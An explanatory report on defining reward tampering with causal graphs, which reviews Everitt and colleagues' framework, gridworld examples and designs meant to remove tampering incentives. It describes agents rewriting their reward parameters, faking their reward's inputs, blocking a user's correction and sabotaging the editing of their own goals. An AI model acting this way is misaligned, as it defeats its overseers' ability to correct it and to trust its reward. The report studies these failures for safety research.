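# Defining reward tampering with causal graphs when an agent has no separate reward variable

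## What do causal graphs say about agents and their rewards?

Reward tampering is an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to take actions that maximise a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers design the reward in the hope that an agent that collects a lot of it will also have done the intended task. But if the agent can interfere with whatever produces the reward, such as the code that computes it, it may collect plenty of reward without doing the task. An older and looser name for this is wireheading. The stock example is a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats kept pressing the button that activated them until they forgot to eat and sleep.

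Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give the standard formal account in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They draw the agent and its surroundings as a graph of causes and effects, and label certain nodes "reward". The label is easy to place for a program, because somebody wrote the reward function and can point to it. Nobody wrote one for a rat, whose brain computes whatever works as reward from its own states. An observer may have to guess from the rat's behaviour which quantity that is, or whether any single quantity fits. No published definition of tampering seems to cover that case, though any attempt at one still needs the graphs.

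### Variables, arrows and interventions

In an introduction for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain causal arrows using the example of a garden. An arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass because turning the sprinkler on today would change how green the grass is tomorrow. No arrow runs from the grass to the sprinkler because making the grass green tomorrow, by whatever means, would not change whether the sprinkler is on today.

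A structural causal model makes this exact. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take the definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has a set of variables, and each variable V has its own noise term ε and its own function f, so that

V = f(direct causes of V, ε).

The noise terms are independent of one another and follow some probability distribution. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. Once their values are fixed, one can compute every variable in turn, starting with those that have no causes in the graph. This works because the arrows never form a cycle.

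An intervention on a variable replaces its function and leaves every other function unchanged. The simplest kind, do(X = x), replaces the function with a constant, so that X takes the value x regardless of its usual causes. *Causality, mediation and time* notes that Pearl calls this surgery, an operation that cuts the arrows into X and changes nothing else. A soft intervention substitutes a different function, which may still depend on the usual causes.

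Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Suppose Mr Jones runs his garden sprinkler exactly when it isn't raining. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that it isn't raining, but someone who forces it on learns nothing about the weather, because they have replaced the rule that tied the sprinkler to the rain.

The model can also answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. To find out whether the grass would have been green without the sprinkler, we infer from the observations that the weather was dry, switch the sprinkler off in the model, keep the weather fixed and recompute. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass would not have been green.

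### Decisions, utilities and chance

A structural causal model does not mark any part of a system as an agent, so researchers borrow from influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead use these diagrams to predict what a system will do once it has been trained to optimise an objective.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond nodes are utilities, real numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximize; for a reinforcement learning agent, these are the rewards. Round nodes are chance nodes, which represent all other variables. Solid arrows into chance and utility nodes show causal influence. Dotted arrows into decisions are called information links, because they show what the agent knows when it decides. In the garden example, rain is a chance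 node, the sprinkler is Mr Jones's decision and the greenness of the grass is his utility. A dotted arrow from rain to the sprinkler means that he looks at the weather before he decides.

A missing information link also matters, because it shows that the agent doesn't observe a variable when it makes its decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the program observes only a step count. The diagram therefore has a dotted arrow to the decision from the step count but none from physical activity. The recommendation can depend on activity only to the extent that the step count indicates it.

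The decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called its policy. A policy is a rule for making a choice based on what the agent observes, perhaps with some randomness. Adding the policy and functions for the other nodes gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can intervene as before and compute the expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Mr Jones's policy is optimal if he waters whenever it isn't raining, since what he does in the rain makes no difference to the grass.

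### Instrumental goals and the path rule

Agents pursue some things only as a means to an end. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Both conditions are necessary. In the post *incentives from a causal perspective*, for example, Mr Jones would like to control the weather, but no chain of arrows leads from his decision to the rain, so controlling it cannot be one of his instrumental goals.

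The basic path rule follows from this. Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision D to a utility U, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way (D → … → X → … → U). If no directed path runs from D to X, the agent's decision does not affect X. If none runs from X to U, changing X does not affect the utility, so in either case the agent gains nothing through X.

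For example, suppose a recommender system chooses posts and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from decision to utility. Influencing them can therefore be an instrumental goal, even though nobody asked for it. *Agent Incentives* suggests that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the system a reason to pick posts that stir strong feelings. The paper proposes instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through the influenced opinions.

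The rule can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X. The function for Y can ignore X altogether. For graphs with a single decision, *Agent Incentives* shows that wherever such a path exists, some choice of functions and probabilities gives the agent an incentive to influence X, so no rule based on the arrows alone could exclude more. Whether the incentive exists in a particular case depends on the actual functions and probabilities.

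The same paper gives a numerical test for what it terms an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. The test compares two expected utilities under an optimal policy. One is the ordinary expected utility. The other is the expected value of U_{X_d}, the utility when X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still responds to the decision the agent actually made. The agent has the incentive if the two differ for every optimal policy. In other words, the agent has the incentive if its choice of how to influence X would matter when made separately from all its other influences. The test excludes side effects, since an optimal policy may always change X in a particular way, but the agent has no incentive to control X if X has no bearing on the utility.

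If every path from a variable to a utility passes through the agent's own later decisions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for that variable is to make it more informative about something else.

### A forager with a gauge

Consider a minimal example, invented for this report. A forager, which could be an animal or a robot, makes a single decision D to go left, go right or press a reset. Its energy E is then either 1 or 0. Energy becomes 1 with probability 0.8 after left and 0.2 after right. After a reset it is always 0, since the forager has found no food. The forager also has an internal satiety gauge G, which measures how well fed it is. The gauge copies E, except that the reset sets it to 1. The causal graph therefore has the arrows D → E, E → G and D → G.

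The structural causal model for this example needs one noise term, a random draw of a whole number from 1 to 10. After left, E is 1 if the draw is 8 or lower. After right, E is 1 if the draw is 2 or lower. After a reset, E is always 0. The function for the gauge is G = 1 if D = reset, and G = E otherwise. Because E and G are always 0 or 1, the expected value of each is the probability that it is 1.

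| Decision | Expected energy | Expected gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reset | 0 | 1 |

A forager that maximises energy goes left, but one that maximises the gauge reading resets the gauge to full and gets no food.

The difference between observing and intervening explains why the gauge is normally useful. Suppose the forager tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right and never resets. Its energy is then 1 with probability one half, and anyone who sees the gauge at 1 can be certain that the energy is 1 too. If someone instead sets the gauge to 1 from outside, the probability that the energy is 1 remains one half. The reset makes the reading uninformative in the same way, and the forager also misses its meal.

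By the path rule, if energy is the utility, influencing the gauge cannot be an instrumental goal, because no directed path leads from G to E. The gauge still moves when the forager goes left and finds food, but only as a side effect. If the gauge is the utility, energy lies on the path D → E → G, so influencing energy could be an instrumental goal. With the numbers above it isn't one, because the best decision is to reset, and after a reset the gauge reads 1 whatever the energy is. Giving E the value it would have had if the forager had gone left therefore doesn't change the gauge.

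The answer changes if the reset is unreliable, even though the graph's arrows stay the same. Suppose the reset sets the gauge to 1 only half the time and otherwise leaves it to copy E. Resetting then yields an expected reading of 0.5, and going left is better because it yields 0.8. If E took the value it would have had after going right, the expected reading would drop to 0.2, so the forager now has an incentive to influence its energy.

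The forager can be drawn in more than one way. The definition in *Agent Incentives* forbids arrows out of a utility node, so a modeller who draws E as a utility node cannot also draw E → G. The modeller can either add a separate utility node that copies E or drop the ban, as Everitt and colleagues did in 2019 because the ban made some situations awkward to model. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use no utility nodes. They treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, because separate utility nodes can misdescribe how two agents' utilities are related. In their example, one agent wants more bicycles in the world and the other wants fewer, so their utilities are related logically, not causally. On this convention, the energy-maximiser and the gauge-maximiser share one graph with nodes D, E and G, and differ only in the utility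 function that the modeller attaches to it.

That leaves a lot to the modeller's judgement. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that people who analyse agents often assume a causal model without much justification, and that a mistake in the model carries over into conclusions about safety. They propose settling such choices by experiment, using extra nodes called mechanism variables, each of which represents the rule that determines an ordinary variable.

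With the reward labels removed, an observer still knows the three variables, the arrows and all the probabilities, and sees the forager press reset. If energy is the forager's reward, it has made a mistake and lost an expected 0.8. If the gauge reading is its reward, it has done as well as it could, and it is not obvious that this is improper. The published definition of tampering doesn't settle whether the reset is tampering, because it requires a reward function that somebody has already singled out, and nobody has labelled either variable as the reward.

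## How is reward tampering defined when the reward is a marked variable?

The definition that does not settle the forager's case comes from Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering paper. They treat the reward function as a part of the world that the agent's actions can change, and add a second function, which the agent cannot change, to represent what the user actually wanted.

### A reward function that can change

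Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state S_t and takes an action A_t, which together determine the probabilities of the next state S_{t+1}. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent's actions do not change this function.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that this may be false in practice, because some physical system computes the reward and the agent may be able to modify that system. The model therefore needs a reward parameter, Θ, whose value can differ from one time step to the next. One can think of Θ as the settings of the reward program, and of R as the formula that turns a state and some settings into a number. This gives the following quantities:

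- the observed reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_t);
- the intended reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_∗);
- the next settings follow an update rule, P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, S_t, A_t, Θ_∗).

Θ_t is the implemented reward function and Θ_∗ is the intended one. Θ_∗ never changes, and no arrow leads to it from the agent's decisions. The update rule includes Θ_∗ because the user knows what they want and may correct the implemented reward function accordingly. It includes the action A_t because the agent may be able to change that function too.

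A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards. In the causal influence diagram, its first action can affect the next reward along two paths. Along A_1 → S_2 → R_2, the agent earns reward by changing the state. Along A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, it earns reward by changing how the state is rewarded. By the path rule, influencing Θ_2 can be an instrumental goal, unless the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state and so can't be improved.

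The path rule doesn't distinguish the improper route from the proper one, because S_2 and Θ_2 both lie on paths from decision to reward. The 2019 version of the paper used "tampering incentive" for any incentive to control a variable on such a path, which taken literally would include an incentive to do the intended task. The distinction depends on the user, who benefits from the state and rarely cares about the settings for their own sake.

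### Breaking the intended conditions

A user who installs a reward function expects it to match the intended one only under certain conditions. For a reward program on a computer, these might be that only the user edits the program and that the user sees accurate reports before editing it. Everitt and colleagues define reward-function tampering as the agent influencing the implemented reward function, or the way it gets updated, so that the intended conditions no longer hold.

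The same change to the settings can therefore be tampering or not, depending on what caused it. A change made by the user is a correction, and one caused by a hardware fault is an accident. An agent can also tamper by keeping the settings as they are, for example by blocking a correction the user was about to make.

Tampering in this sense is narrower than getting reward without doing the task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found that it could score more by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues call this reward gaming, since the agent exploited a mistake in the scoring rule without changing the rule.

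### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of square tiles. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The observed reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1, and the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two tiles in the grid each hold one parameter, which changes sign when the agent stands on that tile.

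Suppose that one diamond and two rocks are within reach and that the parameters start at their intended values. The formula then gives these rewards for the final state:

| Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver the diamond and both rocks | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the rock parameter, then deliver all three | 3 | −1 |
| Flip the rock parameter, then deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |

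A standard agent chooses the third plan, which has the highest observed reward and leaves the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. In the fourth plan, the observed and intended rewards agree because no rock is in the goal area to reveal the wrong setting, but the agent has still tampered if the user expected it to leave the tile alone. Comparing the two rewards only in the states the agent reaches can therefore miss tampering.

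It can also indicate tampering when there has been none. In the 2021 version of the example, the implemented reward function starts out wrong, so the observed and intended rewards can differ before the agent has changed anything.

### Tampering with what the reward function reads

An agent can leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. To model this, Everitt and colleagues suppose that the reward function has no direct access to the state. It reads an observation,

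O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t),

where the new parameter Θ^O describes how the observation depends on the features of the state that matter for the task. Some variation in Θ^O is harmless. If the reward function reads the agent's own camera, for instance, the view changes whenever the agent turns its head. The user therefore has a range of variation in mind, and reward-input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θ^O outside it.

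The definition is restricted to task-relevant features so that it covers cases such as an agent putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state does not change. But the image no longer depends in the usual way on whether there are diamonds in the goal area.

In the gridworld version, the agent and the reward function both see only four tiles next to the agent, and the reward depends on the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, which is like taping a picture to the lens. It earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.

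The path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2 shows that tampering with the reward function's observations can be an instrumental goal. When the agent shares these observations, though, it also has a reason not to tamper with them, because it needs accurate observations to decide what to do next. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

One remedy is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a reward function exists that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. The paper acknowledges that this is hardly practical, since anyone who could write down the policy could program it in directly. Another remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state, which has its own complications when the reward is internal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*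 (2026) still uses the division into function and input tampering, and classifies its two test cases, a falsified report and a hidden observation, as input tampering.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward function would stop a sufficiently capable agent from tampering with it. They look instead for objectives that leave the agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The simplest is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent predicts which states each plan would lead to and scores them with the reward function's current settings, Θ_t. It scores a future state S_k by R(S_k; Θ_t), where a standard agent would use R(S_k; Θ_k). The agent's actions can't change Θ_t because it is already in place when the agent acts.

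In the gridworld with correct initial settings, this agent gives the third plan a score of −1 and delivers the diamond. To calculate that score, it needs what the paper calls query access, the ability to find out what reward a state would receive without visiting it. Query access is usually easy to provide for a reward function that runs as a program. The function from the state to the observation is much harder to query because it runs through the physical world, so the 2019 version did not propose the same approach for Θ^O.

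*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports a small experiment in a gridworld where words on the tiles state what earns reward and the agent can push the words. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. An agent that optimised the current reward function collected diamonds instead, and it earned less observed reward but did much better on the intended task.

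The idea predates the causal diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof that an agent will not modify its own utility function if it judges changes by its current one and makes only changes that strictly increase the expected value.

But the settings may still change, perhaps because the user corrects them, and then the agent's later actions will serve a different objective from its earlier ones. An agent whose settings at first reward rocks might carry rocks into the goal area and, after a correction, carry them out again. The designer can let the agent plan for such changes or make it ignore them.

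Suppose both parameters start at +1, so the rock setting is wrong, and the user is about to correct it. The agent could block the correction without losing any reward. If it plans for changes of objective, it predicts that after the correction it would deliver only the diamond. By its current settings, that is worth 1, while delivering all three objects, as it would if it blocked the correction, is worth 3. It therefore blocks the correction. The corresponding path is A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, where the settings matter because they guide the agent's later action.

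If an agent ignores changes to its objective, it plans as though its current settings will guide all its later actions. It predicts a reward of 3 whether or not the correction happens, so it has no reason to block the correction. Once corrected, it follows the new settings.

An agent that plans for changes to its settings will protect them. This is useful if the settings are right and the danger comes from accidents or hackers, but harmful if the settings are wrong. An agent that ignores changes lets the user correct it, but does nothing to keep correction possible. For example, suppose its reward counts diamonds, and it can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if it knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function after that, it will start the process.

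An agent that ignores changes to its settings may also change them by accident, for example by stepping on the tile on its way to something else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modification and judges them by its current utility function. The later result for agents that ignore these effects is weaker, because it establishes only that they have no instrumental goal to change their settings.

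Designers may not notice which version they have built. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a learning algorithm such as SARSA, which estimates the value of the actions the agent will take, may naturally produce agents that plan for changes. Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available actions, may produce agents that ignore them.

### Private, state-based and uninformative

These results depend on assumptions about the reward function. Each assumption removes an arrow, or the use of an arrow, through which the function's future settings could matter to an agent that judges everything by the current settings.

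The reward function is private if its settings influence the world only through the agent's actions. This excludes the arrow Θ_2 → S_3. The privacy assumption fails if other agents can read the settings and respond to them. In open-source game theory, for example, players see each other's programs before they play, and changing one's reward function can be essential for making a good contract. An agent might then change its settings to influence how others treat it, even though it still judges the outcome by its current settings.

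The reward function is state-based if the reward it assigns depends on the state S_k and not on the settings Θ_k. The causal graph then has no arrow from Θ_k to the reward that the agent is now optimising. A function that gave extra reward for every future step on which the rock parameter was +1 would violate this assumption, because the agent would want to flip the parameter to +1. A function that penalised every change to the settings would also violate it. The 2016 paper made a similar assumption, called modification independence, and noted that such penalties could also discourage useful modifications, such as one that makes the agent compute faster.

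The reward function is uninformative if the agent can't learn anything useful about the world from its settings that it couldn't learn from the state. Suppose a delivery company lowers the reward for one route because a bridge on it has closed. A robot that notices the new settings can infer that the bridge is closed, so the settings are informative. The robot would then have a reason to influence them, but only to make them better evidence. An agent that ignores changes of objective doesn't need the assumption that the reward function is uninformative if its designer makes it plan as though its later actions will not use the settings as evidence.

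### Learning the intended reward function

In current-reward-function optimisation, the current function may be wrong. In uninfluenceable learning, the agent aims at Θ_∗ directly. It cannot see Θ_∗, so it treats corrections and other feedback as evidence about it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if it learns the reward function by learning facts about the environment. They call a process unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

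Everitt and colleagues describe two designs. In direct learning, the agent starts with a probability distribution over Θ_∗ and a model of how likely each piece of feedback would be under each value. It updates this distribution by Bayes' rule and maximises the expected intended reward. Its actions can change the feedback but not Θ_∗, so its only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative. In the counterfactual design, the agent estimates which settings the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some known safe policy, and uses those settings to score the actual states.

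In the 2019 version's numerical example, the user wants diamonds, and an expert truthfully tells the agent so at the start. The agent then takes two actions. Each time, it can gather rocks, which always succeeds; look for diamonds, which succeeds a quarter of the time; or ask the expert or a fool for more feedback. The fool always says "rock". A successful find earns a reward of 1 if it matches the latest feedback.

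Looking for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock yields 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. A direct learner with a correct model of the feedback predicts that the fool would say "rock" in any case, so it learns nothing from the answer and assigns the plan a value of 0. The counterfactual agent also assigns the plan 0, as long as the safe policy never visits the fool.

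The proviso and the phrase "with a correct model" matter most here. A direct learner whose model of the feedback is wrong may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. To guard against this, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that ignores possible changes to its own learning process when it plans, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing a faulty process.

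All these designs assume that the intended task stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences change. It warns that an agent that keeps optimising a person's initial reward function will probably lock that function in, and may serve the person arbitrarily badly by their later standards.

### Why a standard decision process cannot show tampering

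Everitt and colleagues remark that nobody can tell from a standard Markov decision process whether an agent has tampered with its reward. In the gridworld, this is because a full state can list the position of every object and the values of the two parameters. Assigning each full state its observed reward then gives an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function. A state with all three objects delivered and both parameters at +1 has a reward of 3, and an agent that reaches it has done as well as it could.

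In a different world, the rock tile could be the switch of a stone crusher. While the crusher is off, rocks in the goal area are a nuisance, worth −1 each. When it is on, it turns them into gravel that the user can sell, so each rock is worth +1. The states, probabilities and rewards are the same as before, but stepping on the tile is now part of the task. Since the same decision process describes both worlds, the modeller has to add what distinguishes them, which is the division of the full state into S_t and Θ_t, together with Θ_∗ and the intended conditions.

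Standard formulations assume that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, so they cannot represent tampering. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) therefore separate the two and add a corruption function that describes how the state can distort the feedback before it reaches the agent.

In Kumar and colleagues' simulated world, the distance between two blocks stores the reward. To record a reward of 2, the system places the second block 2 units to the right of where the first block started. If the agent then pushes the second block 3 units further right, the reading is 5 until the system next moves the block back. If the agent instead pushes the first block 3 units to the left, the reading is also 5, but every later reading will be 3 too high. An observer can call either push a corruption only because the environment's designer has specified the true reward.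 Even so, Kumar and colleagues find tampering tricky to define precisely, although people have clear intuitions about particular cases.

### What the definition takes as given

To apply the 2021 definition and the results that go with it, a modeller needs five things.

1. An action boundary separates the agent from its surroundings and fixes which events are its actions. Everitt and colleagues assume well-defined action and observation channels and discrete time steps. The choice is less obvious for a neural network, whose decision could be its outward behaviour or its internal activity. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *reward hacking from a causal perspective*, argue for the internal activity, because retraining with different feedback changes how that activity arises but not how behaviour follows from it.

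2. The model needs a marked reward, a node that somebody has labelled as the quantity the agent maximises. The definition offers no way to find that node.

3. The reward function has to be separable from the rest of the state, so that one can say which part of the world is Θ_t and which part it evaluates. Current-reward-function optimisation also requires query access to it.

4. The results also assume that the reward function is private. One could still define tampering without this assumption, but an agent that judges the future by its current reward function might then have reasons to tamper after all.

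5. The intended conditions require a user or designer who wanted a particular reward function and expected the implemented one to match it under certain circumstances. Where no such person exists, any claim that an influence is improper needs some other standard, such as the function for which a reward system evolved.

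## What goes wrong when the reward is computed inside the agent?

The marked definition makes five assumptions. Four concern the agent and its reward function: an action boundary, a marked reward, a reward function that is separable and open to queries, and privacy. The fifth, the intended conditions, depends on a user and is a separate difficulty. Moving the reward inside the agent doesn't necessarily break all of the first four, and which ones fail depends on how the agent gets its reward.

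### Four kinds of agent

Some animals and robots have a distinct module that monitors the body's needs and produces a signal that works as reward. The forager's satiety gauge is a simple example. Someone who knows how the agent is wired can label the module's output as the reward and treat the module as part of the environment for the rest of the agent. The problem is that such a module tends to have other functions too, and the rest of the agent often can't query it.

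Other agents grade their own work. A program might write an essay, give it a mark out of ten and learn from the mark. The mark is easy to find, and the program has query access because it can also mark an essay it has only sketched. But the program does the marking itself. If the modeller treats marking as an action, the agent chooses its own reward. If the modeller treats it as part of the environment, the same network is part of both the agent and the environment, and training the program to write better may change how it marks.

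The closest published analysis concerns actor-critic algorithms, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict how much reward they will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, and the critic minimises its own error. In a one-step version, the action changes the state and the state determines the true reward, but the critic's prediction depends on the action alone. The path rule therefore gives neither component an incentive to influence the state, although the two together seem to pursue the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with one agent whose utility is the true reward, reproduces the results of interventions on the pair. So whether influencing the state can be an instrumental goal depends on whether the modeller treats the actor alone or both components together as the agent. The proof assumes a true reward for the critic to predict,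 which is missing when a program receives only the scores it gives itself.

In a large neural network, whatever functions as reward may be spread over many units that nobody has located. The modeller then has no node to mark as reward, no function to separate from the rest of the state, and nothing to query. The action boundary is also unclear, since the same units may both evaluate and decide. The modeller can't check privacy either, because that requires knowing where the reward function's arrows start.

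Finally, engineers often stop computing reward when training ends. The finished policy still has clear inputs and outputs, but it receives no reward while it runs. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. They model online learning, in which the agent keeps learning during deployment. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form, but leave the details to others.

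A policy that receives no reward can't gain any by tampering, but it may have learned to pursue something else. Byrnes discusses this possibility in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, writing that planning may or may not emerge in agents trained without a built-in world model, and that its goal may or may not match the reward function. If an agent does learn to plan, the goal of its plans is a candidate for internal reward, and the modeller again has to find it in a network.

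No published source seems to sort agents in this way. The entries below are inferences from the assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state.

| Agent | Action boundary | Marked reward | Separable and open to queries | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a module that reads bodily needs | Holds | Holds if the wiring is known | Separable, but often closed to queries | Usually fails |
| Grades its own work | Unclear | Holds | Open to queries, but not separable | Fails if others read and react to the marks |
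| Has a reward spread through a network | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Impossible to check |
| Runs without reward after training | Holds | Fails | No running function to query | Does not apply |

### A reward function with other jobs

Privacy requires that the reward function's settings influence the world only through the agent's actions. But in a brain, the machinery that evaluates a plan also prepares the body for it. Byrnes suggests that when a person considers a plan, several brain areas predict the bodily reactions it calls for, such as tensing up, salivating, laughing or cringing. The hypothalamus and brainstem then use these predictions to judge how desirable the plan is. A change in what somebody finds funny would therefore also change when they laugh, and the people around them would hear the difference.

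This matters even for an agent that judges the future by its current reward function. Suppose the forager's gauge also controls its alertness. The forager normally finds food with probability 0.8 when it goes left, but a low reading makes it more alert and raises the probability to 0.9. Before setting out, the forager can turn the gauge down so that the reading is low whatever the forager has eaten. Food is worth 1 under the current gauge rule, so turning the gauge down raises the value of the trip from 0.8 to 0.9. The forager gains by interfering with its own reward function, even though it doesn't care what the gauge will read afterwards.

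Designing the forager to ignore changes to its objective would not help, because that design removes only the incentive that runs through the agent's later choices. The incentive here runs through the body, along the path A_1 → Θ_2 → alertness → S_3 → R_3.

Internal rewards also drive learning, and whether the function is private then depends on what the modeller counts as a decision. If reward changes only which actions the agent later chooses, its influence passes through those actions and the function can still be private. But reward may also build reflexes or change what the agent notices and remembers, and then part of its influence bypasses every decision in the model. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions will often hold only in part, and recommend judging case by case how badly they fail and with what consequences.

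### An agent that cannot ask what it would like

A program can optimise its current reward function by running that function on imagined states. Byrnes argues that brain-like agents can't do this, because they learn what their reward function returns only by observing its output. For example, a person may expect not to enjoy a film the second time and then like it even better.

Such an agent plans with a learned estimate of how rewarding things are. Byrnes describes this as an agent with desires plus a little demon that edits them. If the agent values a situation at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon changes the desires to reduce the discrepancy. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as adjusting the value of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. The system as a whole maximises reward, but the part that plans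 pursues its desires, which can differ from the reward.

Suppose the forager has only ever gone left or right, and its reward is the gauge reading. The gauge has always matched its energy, so a desire for food and a desire for a full gauge fit its experience equally well. But the reset is worth 0 to a forager that wants food and 1 to one that wants a full gauge. If the forager could query the current gauge rule, it would find that a state without food scores 0, and it would go left. Without query access, its choice depends on which desire it happened to acquire.

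Byrnes gives a reason to expect the desire for food to win. People learn early that eating candy predicts certain rewards. When they later learn that certain signals in their brains predict the same rewards, there is no prediction error left for the demon to correct, so the signals don't become attractive. He thinks almost all humans have a weak drive to wirehead, meaning they want more reward if other things are equal, but not a drive that overrides everything else they care about.

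The forager is protected only until it presses the reset button by accident. The gauge then reads 1, when the forager, which wants food, had predicted 0. The demon therefore raises the value of whatever the forager had in mind, which may be the button.

In Byrnes's account, part of the reward function can respond to imagined cases, which allows a limited kind of query. When someone thinks of eating a salty cracker, a learned assessment predicts that the plan involves eating salt. The brainstem gets information about salt levels directly from the body, and if they are low, it rewards the thought before the person has eaten anything. But if the assessment is wrong, the reward function responds to the wrong case. The reward also depends on the agent's learned beliefs as well as the state of the body, whereas in textbook reinforcement learning it doesn't depend on those beliefs.

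An agent that knows about the demon can have desires about it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his preference for chocolate ice cream gave way to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects that by default the agent would sabotage the demon to keep its goals stable, unless it had come to endorse the editing. The marked definition doesn't clearly cover such sabotage, because it concerns influence on the reward function or its updates, and this agent would freeze its desires without changing either.

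### When other states make up the reward

The forager's gauge is a physical part with its own state. It can read 1 while energy is 0, so the arrow from energy to the gauge is an ordinary causal arrow. An internal reward need not have its own state. Suppose an observer finds that a creature behaves as if it maximised W = energy + warmth, and calls W its reward. W cannot change unless energy or warmth changes.

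This causes trouble because a standard causal model allows all its variables to be set at once, to any combination of values. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, give the example of total cholesterol, taken as the sum of LDL and HDL. Nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because the two parts add up to 190. The relation is constitutive, meaning that the parts make up the total rather than cause it. Likewise, an arrow from energy to W would not be causal.

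Drawing W as a node anyway can mislead readers of the graph. Researchers use a rule called d-separation to tell from the arrows which variables must be independent. Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show that when some variables are deterministic functions of others, the rule becomes incomplete, meaning that it can miss cases where two variables are independent.

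Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating utilities as functions of the variables rather than as nodes. Logically related nodes, as in their bicycle example, would violate the usual assumption that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent of one another. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) also defines utility as a function of the variables in a causal graph, and uses causal information to work out which parts of that function depend on each other.

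The path rule can be adapted to this convention, although this is an inference. Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if the agent's decision can affect X, and X either is a variable that the utility function depends on or can affect such a variable. But the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, which represented reward-function tampering, loses its last arrow because R_2 is no longer a node. For the creature with reward W, any tampering with the reward's value has to occur on a causal path to energy or warmth.

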